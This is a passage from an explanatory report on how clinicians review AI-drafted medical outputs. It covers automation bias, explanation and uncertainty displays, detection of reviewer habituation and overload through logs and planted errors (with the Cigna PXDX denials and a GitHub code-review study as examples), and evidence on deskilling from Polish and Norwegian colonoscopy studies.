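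The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 19.2). It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the group that saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't clearly support that conclusion. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time with a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step version was also right in more cases (80% compared with 75%), and radiologists were somewhat more likely to accept its correct answers. These two differences could explain much of the advantage. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in a statistical model that adjusted for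 the AI's correctness, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong. The AI made only four errors in the step-by-step version, too few to show how well radiologists catch them.

The list did worst when its top diagnosis was wrong, and radiologists followed that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of such cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, so people stop looking for a sixth, even though the list shows them alternatives that a single recommendation would not. A clinic using this format should test it with cases in which the right answer is missing from the list.

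Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much work it saves. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. A radiologist can quickly compare a sentence about a shadow in the left lung with the scan, but a paragraph on why one drug suits a patient better than another may take longer to check than choosing the drug. The step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words and the single diagnoses 63, which adds about half a minute at ordinary reading speed.

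Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which explanation works. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied by format. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians trusted and accepted AI advice more when its explanations were in a format designed for clinicians, but higher acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right.

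### Uncertainty

A display of uncertainty can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The strongest support comes from the traffic-light trial described earlier, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The gain was about half the loss that flawed advice caused among physicians in the same team's previous trial, although the two trials used different models. The physicians who saw the traffic light also saw the model's general accuracy, so the trial can't show which of the two helped.

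The traffic light is probably the safer of the two, because it is set for each case and can change when the AI starts to fail. A figure from past tests may be out of date, like the 96% in the heart-sound experiment. But if the language models behind the traffic light make the same mistake as the AI, the reviewer sees a green light on a wrong answer and may check it less carefully than with no light. A planted-error test should include wrong outputs with a green light and report their catch rate separately.

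A sharp cutoff in how the AI's confidence is displayed can exaggerate small differences. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding, marked by a red triangle if it was 60% or more. Those who had the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings with confidence between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. The AI was only slightly more confident in the second group, so most of the jump probably came from the triangle. Among radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output, the share rose only from 25% to 40%.

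Reviewers may use even precise probabilities badly. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people update their beliefs, attributes this kind of result to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and overlooking that it was based partly on the same information as their own judgement.

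In the Harvard study, AI advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, while uncertain advice did harm. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about on its own, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. Letting the AI read cases on its own would remove clinician approval from many of them. A clinic that wants to keep approval could withhold drafts when the AI is uncertain and have clinicians write their own. Those cases would take as long as they did before the clinic had AI.

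### Sources and reasons

Linking each claim in a draft to its source should make checking easier. For example, a nurse could click on "your kidney test last week was normal" and see the result. This expectation follows from the finding that explanations help when checking takes little effort, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites a study of 30 health professionals in which seeing the evidence behind the AI's assessments helped them judge how far to trust it. In the study by Goh and colleagues, some of the physicians who worked with GPT-4 asked for citations. Neither study measured whether sources helped reviewers catch more errors.

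People may approve wrong outputs partly because the outputs are hard to check. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly with nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The researchers suggest this happened because some seemed plausible, saved effort or were hard to verify.

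A reviewer may trust a linked claim without opening the link, and links don't cover information the draft leaves out. The software could partly address omissions by listing recent abnormal results that the draft doesn't mention. At ten seconds per link, a nurse with 90 seconds per draft could open only a few, so the clinic should limit links to claims that could cause harm if wrong, such as doses and test results.

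A system can also require reviewers to give a reason for each approval. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. The most effective designs tended to be the most frustrating, and frustrated reviewers may paste the same reason every time.

Reviewers who give a reason after seeing the AI's answer may also just repeat the AI's argument. In Yan's experiment, both groups had to choose a reason as well as a teaching plan, but the group that saw the misleading advice first still followed it more often. A narrow question, such as which test result supports the dose, would be harder to answer without looking at the chart.

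Reviewers' reasons for their decisions can be useful to managers even if giving them doesn't improve the decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. Some had noticed something they had missed, while others had trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. If most reviewers' answers are that they trusted the AI more than themselves, the manager has an early sign of automation bias.

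If the software asks for a reason only when a reviewer rejects an output, approving is easier than rejecting. Asking for a reason in both cases removes this difference, but if each reason takes 15 seconds, a nurse who reviews 40 drafts in an hour would spend ten minutes of it giving reasons. A clinic could ask for reasons only on the riskiest outputs.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved an output may defer to the colleague as well as to the AI, and so miss the same errors the colleague missed. The software should therefore hide the first decision from the second reviewer.

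A second reviewer can also spoil correct outputs. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors but spoils 2% of correct outputs, which leaves 39 wrong outputs per 1,000. If an equally skilled colleague then checks all 1,000, about 35 end up wrong, a small gain for twice the work. If the AI errors that the first reviewer missed are harder to spot and the colleague catches only 30% of them, about 41 outputs end up wrong, slightly more than with one reviewer.

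The colleague would do better to check only the 49 outputs that the first reviewer changed, of which 30 are proper corrections and 19 are false overrides. If the colleague catches 60% of the false overrides, about 28 wrong outputs remain in total, with about 5% more reviews. This check would not catch the 20 AI errors that the first reviewer approved, so the clinic could also send the colleague every output of the most dangerous kinds.

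The clinic shouldn't rely on reviewers to ask for a second opinion. The veterinary radiologists who disagreed with the AI were less likely to want one if they had made their own judgment before seeing its output than if they had seen it from the start. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, a study of wrist injuries, physicians with AI consulted a senior doctor in 11% of cases and those without it in 21%, though the difference could be due to chance. The software should therefore select cases for a second review by fixed rules, based on factors such as the type of drug or whether the reviewer and the AI disagree.

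## Detecting habituation and overload in daily use

Reviewers who catch most errors in their first month may catch far fewer after a year of mostly correct outputs. They may also miss errors because they have too many cases. Managers usually look for both problems in the software's logs, which record what reviewers did but don't show whether they were right. To check reviewers' accuracy, a clinic has to plant errors in live work or have someone check a sample of approved outputs.

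### What the logs can reveal

*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an automatic check on reviewers who approve changes to an AI agent's routine procedures. The software would record how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject a change and how often they open the evidence. If someone approves changes within seconds, never opens the evidence and rejects nothing for three months, the system would no longer adopt new procedures for that task without a person's approval. Nobody has yet shown that such a check works.

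A clinic could also track edits and unbroken runs of approvals. Each of these traces can change for harmless reasons.

| Trace | Change that suggests habituation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Rises | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Active time per case | Falls | The reviewer has learned the software, or the cases are easier |
| Edits | Become rarer | The drafts match the reviewer's style better |
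| Source records opened | Become rarer | The draft now displays the relevant results |
| Runs of approvals | Become longer | The AI makes fewer mistakes |

Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients provide several examples. In the New York study described earlier, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, staff used 12% of drafts at first and 20% after the health system improved the prompts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by Afshar and colleagues in which use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%. The first figure came from 27 physicians, and the second from a group that also included 17 nurses, so the rise may only mean that nurses liked the drafts more.

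Physicians can also make fewer edits without becoming less careful. Researchers at Dartmouth trained an AI on individual physicians' writing and cut editing time by 26% (Shryock, 2026, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). Some of that reduction probably came from drafts that sounded more like the physician, which has little to do with whether the medical advice was right. A familiar style might even make a wrong draft easier to approve.

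The early logs contain few signs of careless approval. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, average use of the drafts ranged from 12% to about 36%, and the clinicians in Afshar's study sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. But most of these pilots were short, and their users were still deciding whether the tool was any good. Habituation is more likely once staff use most drafts and rarely find anything wrong with them.

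### Why approval rates are ambiguous

If a reviewer never changes a correct output, the share of outputs they change equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate. A log records this product but not the error rate or the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer approves 92% of drafts in the first month and 96% a year later. The table gives two possible explanations.

| | First month | A year later, with a better AI | A year later, with a less careful reviewer |
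|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Drafts approved unchanged | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Drafts wrong after review | 2% | 1% | 6% |

The approval rate is the same whether the AI has improved or the reviewer has become less careful, but patients receive six times as many wrong replies in the second case. Looking at several traces together is of limited help, because a better AI would also lead to fewer edits and longer runs of approvals.

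Even careful reviewers often approve many drafts in a row without changes. Someone who handles 40 drafts a day sees about 2,500 in three months. If they change 3% of them, they can expect to approve 100 in a row three or four times in that period by chance. A run of 240 would occur in only about one such period in 20, so it is a more sensible point for a colleague to recheck the approved drafts.

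Having no rejections at all can be stronger evidence. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the reviewer should correct about 15 drafts in those three months. Correcting none would be almost impossible by chance. But if the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer has a 22% chance of finding nothing to correct. The trigger that Weber and Taneja propose therefore works only when the clinic knows roughly how often the AI is wrong.

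Very short review times are the most useful sign of habituation or overload. An adult reading at ordinary speed takes about 48 seconds to read a 200-word draft, so a reviewer who approves it after five seconds cannot have read it all. A longer review time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the draft, because they may have left it open for two minutes while on the phone.

### Eleven thousand reviews of AI-written code

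The clearest long-run data on how reviewers change come from software, not medicine. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who reviewed AI-written code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An AI agent proposes a change to a program, and a reviewer approves it, requests changes or only comments. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten proposals.

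The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. Reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first group and 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

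Yu and colleagues tried to rule out several other explanations:

- **Easier proposals.** The typical size of a proposal stayed about the same, so reviewers were not simply seeing smaller changes.
- **General leniency.** In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for AI-written code rose.
- **The passage of time.** In a statistical model fitted to each reviewer, approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date.
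- **One improving product.** Among people who reviewed code from more than one AI agent, approval rose by about nine or ten points for each of three agents. It fell for a fourth, but that figure came from only ten reviewers.

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code got better. The four main agents all received updates in 2025. If all of them improved, approval would rise for AI-written code but not for human-written code, which is what the researchers found.

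The result on experience is harder to explain by better code alone, because improvements in the code should appear as an effect of calendar date. But each person's review count rises with the date, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which kinds of change the AI handles well, which would give them good reason to trust it more.

Yu and colleagues treat the decline in comments as evidence of habituation, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but still inspect the code just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote no fewer. This is suggestive, but a reviewer who finds fewer flaws has less to comment on. Approving a proposal also usually takes fewer comments than explaining why it needs changes, so comments would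 fall as approvals rose even if the reviewer read every line.

The time data are ambiguous too. The median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. The increase may reflect a growing backlog, and it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers' behaviour can change a great deal within months, but weak evidence that they miss more errors. It is unknown whether physicians change as much. They sign in their own name and may know the patient, which could keep them more careful than volunteers on a software project. But programmers usually have automated tests to catch some of what they miss, and a physician approving a letter does not.

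### What hospitals learned from alerts

Hospitals faced a similar ambiguity with alert fatigue, when clinicians began to dismiss prescribing software's warnings without reading them. Managers could not tell from the share of dismissed warnings whether the clinicians were careless or the warnings were useless, so someone had to check whether each dismissed warning had mattered.

A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how alerts lose their value. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in a test at a large academic hospital, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis but raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. If seven in every 100 patients had sepsis, the tool would flag 18 of the 100, and only two or three of those 18 would have it. A nurse would be right to ignore an alert about seven times in eight, and so would soon learn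 to ignore them all.

Reviewers become habituated to approving AI drafts because most drafts are right, whereas alert fatigue develops because most warnings are wrong. In both cases the quick response is nearly always correct, so reviewers gain little by looking closely. The remedy for alert fatigue is to show fewer, better alerts. A clinic can likewise stop requiring approval for low-risk outputs, but it can't make the remaining drafts worse to keep reviewers alert.

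### Calculating the workload

Overload can look like habituation because a hurried reviewer also approves quickly and edits little. A clinic can check for overload before it looks at anyone's behaviour by calculating the hours of review needed each day. This is the number of daily outputs multiplied by the minutes each one takes to review, divided by 60.

Suppose a group of clinics produces 800 drafts a day and a proper review takes two minutes. Reviewing them all takes 26.7 hours. If each person can spend four hours a day on review, the group needs seven reviewers, or ten if each draft takes three minutes.

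Reviewers can have enough time per draft on average but too little on busy days. If 1,100 drafts arrive on a Monday, seven reviewers with four hours each have about 92 seconds per draft instead of two minutes. They must either check less carefully or leave almost nine hours of work for Tuesday. A manager who compares the time available per draft with the logged time can often see that staffing is the problem.

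The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the scholar Price's warning that rushed health systems, especially poorly funded ones, leave clinicians almost no room for careful oversight. Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight duties. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, argues that having clinicians review every message is impractical and can cause errors through fatigue, while occasional unplanned checks are likely to miss important kinds of failure.

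### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of people approving outputs without time to review them comes from health insurance. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. A Cigna system called PXDX checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which the company would cover the test or procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

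At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about 30 doctors over the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken about 4,000 hours at two minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that clicking through 50 claims took ten seconds.

Habituation doesn't explain these figures. According to former employees, the doctors did not see the patient's file, so even an alert doctor could not have found a wrong denial. Cigna's managers also had the figures, because each month they sent the doctors a spreadsheet showing how many cases each had handled. They used the log to measure productivity, but they could also have used it to detect a meaningless review.

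Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not keep anyone from getting care. That last point is fair, but a patient who has been treated can still be left with the bill. One patient in the report, a physician, had to appeal repeatedly over a $350 blood test before an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, seven months after the test.

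Two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They claim that Cigna failed to give each case the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. The case is ongoing, and the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

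Staff can also agree with software because their employer pressures them to. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes internal documents from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023 the company set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. When an employer punishes disagreement, a high approval rate is not evidence that staff think the software is right.

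### What organisations monitor now

Few organisations seem to check whether their reviewers still catch errors. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention, so the finding shows a gap in the published evidence more clearly than a gap in practice.

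Other reviews suggest that monitoring is often lacking in practice. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which only 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for declining performance. Evans (2026) examined 32 guidance documents on developing and evaluating decision-support software and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch.

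One exception is *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), which describes an AI agent inside a hospital's record system, with continuous technical monitoring and feedback from clinicians as they work. It also points out that studies of AI tools for writing visit notes have mostly measured time saved and burnout, not the notes' accuracy.

Most of this monitoring concerns the AI. Checking whether the model has become less accurate is worthwhile, but it doesn't reveal whether reviewers are paying less attention. Feedback from clinicians is especially weak for this purpose, because they can report only the errors they notice. If habituation sets in, they will complain less often, and managers may conclude that the AI has improved.

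### Checking outcomes

A second expert can measure errors directly by checking approved outputs without knowing who approved them. The outputs must be a random sample, because the error rate in a selected group may differ from the overall rate. For example, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients in private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older Americans, appealed about 12% of the denials of advance permission for care in 2023, and that insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials they appealed. Because these denials were not a random sample, that figure may not reflect the error rate among all denials.

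If a reversal means that the denial was wrong, at least 10% of all denials were wrong. Nobody examined the 88% that weren't appealed, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the share well below 80%. For PXDX, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so its appeals would have revealed even less.

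Checking a random sample of approved drafts gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong, with modest effort. If a pharmacist checks 300 and finds no errors, the error rate among approved drafts is probably below 1%. At two minutes each, this takes ten hours. The sample also picks up kinds of mistakes that nobody would have thought to plant as a test.

But random checks are a slow way to judge an individual reviewer. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the pharmacist has to recheck about 2,900 of the reviewer's cases, almost 100 hours of work, to find 29 real errors that the reviewer either caught or missed. Planted errors take much less work to check because the clinic already knows where they are.

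### An alarm for a falling catch rate

Suppose a clinic's reviewers caught 80% of errors before launch, and it wants an alarm if anyone's catch rate drops to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for a reviewer who still catches 80%. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a reviewer who has fallen to 60%, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of planted errors it needs is approximately

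*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. The clinic would plant 29 errors and raise the alarm if the reviewer missed ten or more. By exact calculation, this rule would raise a false alarm 4.9% of the time and detect the less careful reviewer 79% of the time.

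If the reviewer handles 40 cases a day and one case in 100 contains a planted error, it takes about 72 working days, or more than three months, for the reviewer to see 29 planted errors. Planting errors in one case in 20 would shorten this to about 15 days, but would probably inflate the catch rate, as frequent errors can in a test before launch.

A running tally can detect a decline sooner. Each planted error the reviewer misses adds two points, each one they catch subtracts one, and the tally never goes below zero. The clinic raises the alarm at eight points. A reviewer whose catch rate has dropped to 60% reaches eight points after about 23 planted errors on average, or 58 working days. A reviewer who still catches 80% triggers a false alarm about once every 254 planted errors, or almost three years of work.

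False alarms become more likely as the number of reviewers grows. If 20 careful reviewers each go through a round of 29 planted errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will trigger the alarm by bad luck. An alarm should therefore lead first to a closer check of that person's recent approvals. In the meantime, the clinic handles the work according to its planned fallback levels.

To find the cause of a real decline in a reviewer's performance, the clinic can record how many cases the reviewer had each day and how many they had reviewed in total. If misses cluster on busy days and disappear after a quiet week, the reviewer probably has too much work. If misses increase with the total number of cases reviewed, even on quiet days, habituation is more likely.

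### Pooling, rotation and caps

Pooling results from several reviewers shows sooner how the group is performing. Twenty reviewers who each check 40 cases a day see eight planted errors a day between them, so they reach 29 errors in less than four working days. This is a good way to detect a decline that affects everyone, for instance after a software update makes drafts more fluent.

The group's catch rate can hide a sharp decline in a few reviewers. Suppose 18 of the 20 reviewers still catch 80% of errors while two have dropped to 30%. The group's rate falls only to 75%, and detecting that change takes about 420 planted errors, or 52 working days. With separate tallies, a clinic could detect each reviewer's decline after that reviewer had seen about seven planted errors, which takes 18 working days. It can calculate both rates from the same data.

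Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of the AI's work, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining rotation with training in how to recognise signs of fatigue. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither paper tested them. Rotation would help most if scrutiny recovers after a break, which the clinic could check by comparing catch rates before and after each break. Rotation also slows the monitoring of individual reviewers. A reviewer who spends one week in four reviewing needs about 290 working days to meet 29 planted errors, so a clinic that rotates its staff has to rely more on the pooled figure.

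Volume caps deal with overload more directly. If a reviewer has 80 minutes a day and each case takes two minutes, the cap is 40 cases. The software can enforce it by refusing to open a 41st, but somebody still has to do the remaining work. Without more staff, a cap replaces careless approval with delays, which can also harm patients. The clinic should decide in advance which cases can wait and which it will hand back to people working without the AI.

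### Planting errors in live care

Planting errors in live care means deliberately showing false statements to people who are treating patients, and the most serious risk is that one reaches a patient. Software can block every planted draft after the reviewer approves it, but the block can fail. Eight planted errors a day come to about 1,760 over a working year. If reviewers miss 20% of them and the block fails once in 1,000 times, one would reach a patient about every three years.

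Using invented patients is safer because a message that slips through has no recipient. But a nurse who knows the clinic's patients may notice an unfamiliar name and realise that the case is a test. A clinic could mix invented patients with altered versions of old, closed cases, as long as the software can't send the test messages or add them to the real record. It should avoid altering a current patient's draft, because even an error that the reviewer catches would delay the reply.

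In fairness to reviewers, the clinic should also tell them that it plants errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, but not which cases are planted. Knowing this may make reviewers more careful, which benefits patients as long as the planting continues. It may also make them suspicious of correct drafts, so the clinic should track false overrides too.

Disciplining reviewers for missing planted errors would be a mistake, at least at first. With only a few planted errors per month, each reviewer's score depends heavily on chance, and reviewers who fear discipline may change drafts that were right. Telling reviewers right after each case whether they caught the error is fairer, and gives them practice at spotting mistakes they would otherwise rarely see.

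Some clinicians will object that the time spent on planted cases should go to real patients. Eight planted cases a day, at two minutes each, take 16 minutes in total across 20 people. If the clinic isn't willing to set aside that time, it has to rely on random checks of approved outputs, which take more of an expert's time for each error found.

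## Keeping reviewers able to work without AI

A reviewer can correct an AI's mistake only if they can work out the right answer. Human approval therefore depends on unassisted performance, which is how well the reviewer does the task without AI. Suppose reviewers working alone would get 80% of the cases right that the AI gets wrong, and that they keep their right answer three quarters of the time after seeing the AI's wrong one. They then catch 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of the AI's errors. If their unassisted accuracy on these cases falls to 60%, they catch only 45%, even though they are no more inclined to defer to the AI. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the errors they miss rise from 20 to about 28 per 1,000 outputs.

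Reviewers who do poorly with AI may not have lost any skill. When the British breast-screening readers described earlier used AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the two readings were only six weeks apart, so these readers probably still had the skill and failed to use it. To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them again without the AI.

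### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced physician can lose a skill through lack of practice, while a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that relying too much on AI may be especially harmful early in a career, because physicians learn by doing. According to *Ontological deskilling*, the usual explanation is that trainees lose opportunities to repeat a task and be corrected. The two problems need different remedies because a trainee has no earlier skill level to return to, whereas an experienced physician may recover a skill with practice, and the clinic can compare their results with earlier ones.

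AI helps trainees while they are using it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, senior residents detected 55.4% of cancers without AI and 64.1% with it. Consultants improved only from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found a similar benefit in colonoscopy, in which a physician inspects the large bowel with a camera. Neither study shows how well these doctors would later work without AI, and the colonoscopy analysis identifies this as the priority for future research.

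The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy wants clinicians to have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI. Its position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), reports that 93% of the experts who voted agreed. It makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence.

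Some skills may not be worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says the stethoscope similarly made older ways of examining the heart and lungs unnecessary. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies in the same article that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision, since algorithms can get worse as the world around them changes.

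Ahmad's point is stronger for an approval gate because reviewers use their skills to check the AI, whereas a surgeon who has forgotten how to open the abdomen was not using that skill to check a machine. A clinic should therefore preserve the skills its gate relies on and can let others lapse. A physician who approves drafted replies needs to recognise a possible blood clot from a patient's description, but doesn't need to write elegant letters.

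### The fall in detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the live video. As part of a trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same physicians also did colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to give the physicians time to get used to it.

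The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 physicians had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average. Detection fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

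The physicians may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas are more likely to become cancer, and the average number found stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The physicians found six cancers before the software arrived and eight afterwards.

Deskilling is only one possible reason for the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to treat more people from the waiting list. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the physicians may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study did not report how long physicians spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall,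 12.1 points. If its first three months were unusually good, its rate would tend to fall afterwards even if nobody's skill had changed.

The results with AI are another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole six-point fall. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish patients and working conditions had stayed the same, AI-assisted colonoscopies should have done better than the earlier 28.4%, but they reached only 25.3%. The physicians may have become worse even with help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or quicker examinations, which would also explain part of the six-point fall.

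The physicians also seem to have done too few procedures with AI to lose a skill built up over decades. The data include 734 such procedures, or about 39 per physician, not counting those the researchers left out. A more plausible explanation is that their attention changed, and they waited for the software to mark a polyp instead of searching for one. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less over colonoscopy images when AI was on.

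### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each physician worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

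The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the physician found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the less experienced physicians, this rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. The last figure did not differ significantly from the first after adjustment for differences between patients and physicians. The experienced physicians' rate changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Six of the 13 physicians did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better, and two stayed about the same.

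The table compares the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means physicians were less likely to find something in the later unassisted procedures than in the earlier ones.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| AI-assisted procedures per physician | About 39 | About 181 (experienced), 93 (less experienced) |
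| Timing of the later unassisted procedures | While AI was in use on other days | After the removal of AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), less experienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

### Why the results differ

Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain the difference. The Polish physicians were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling among them may have worn off. The experienced Norwegians did about 174 procedures each in the last phase, and an average over so many could easily hide a poor first few weeks. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to an approval gate, because reviewers keep using AI between the cases they handle alone.

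The outcome measures also differ. The Norwegian one excludes polyps under 5 mm, while the Polish one counts adenomas of any size. AI helps most with small growths, so physicians who come to rely on it might miss more of the small ones. If so, both results could be right. The Norwegian physicians also judged polyp size by eye, and some may have done so differently from one phase to the next.

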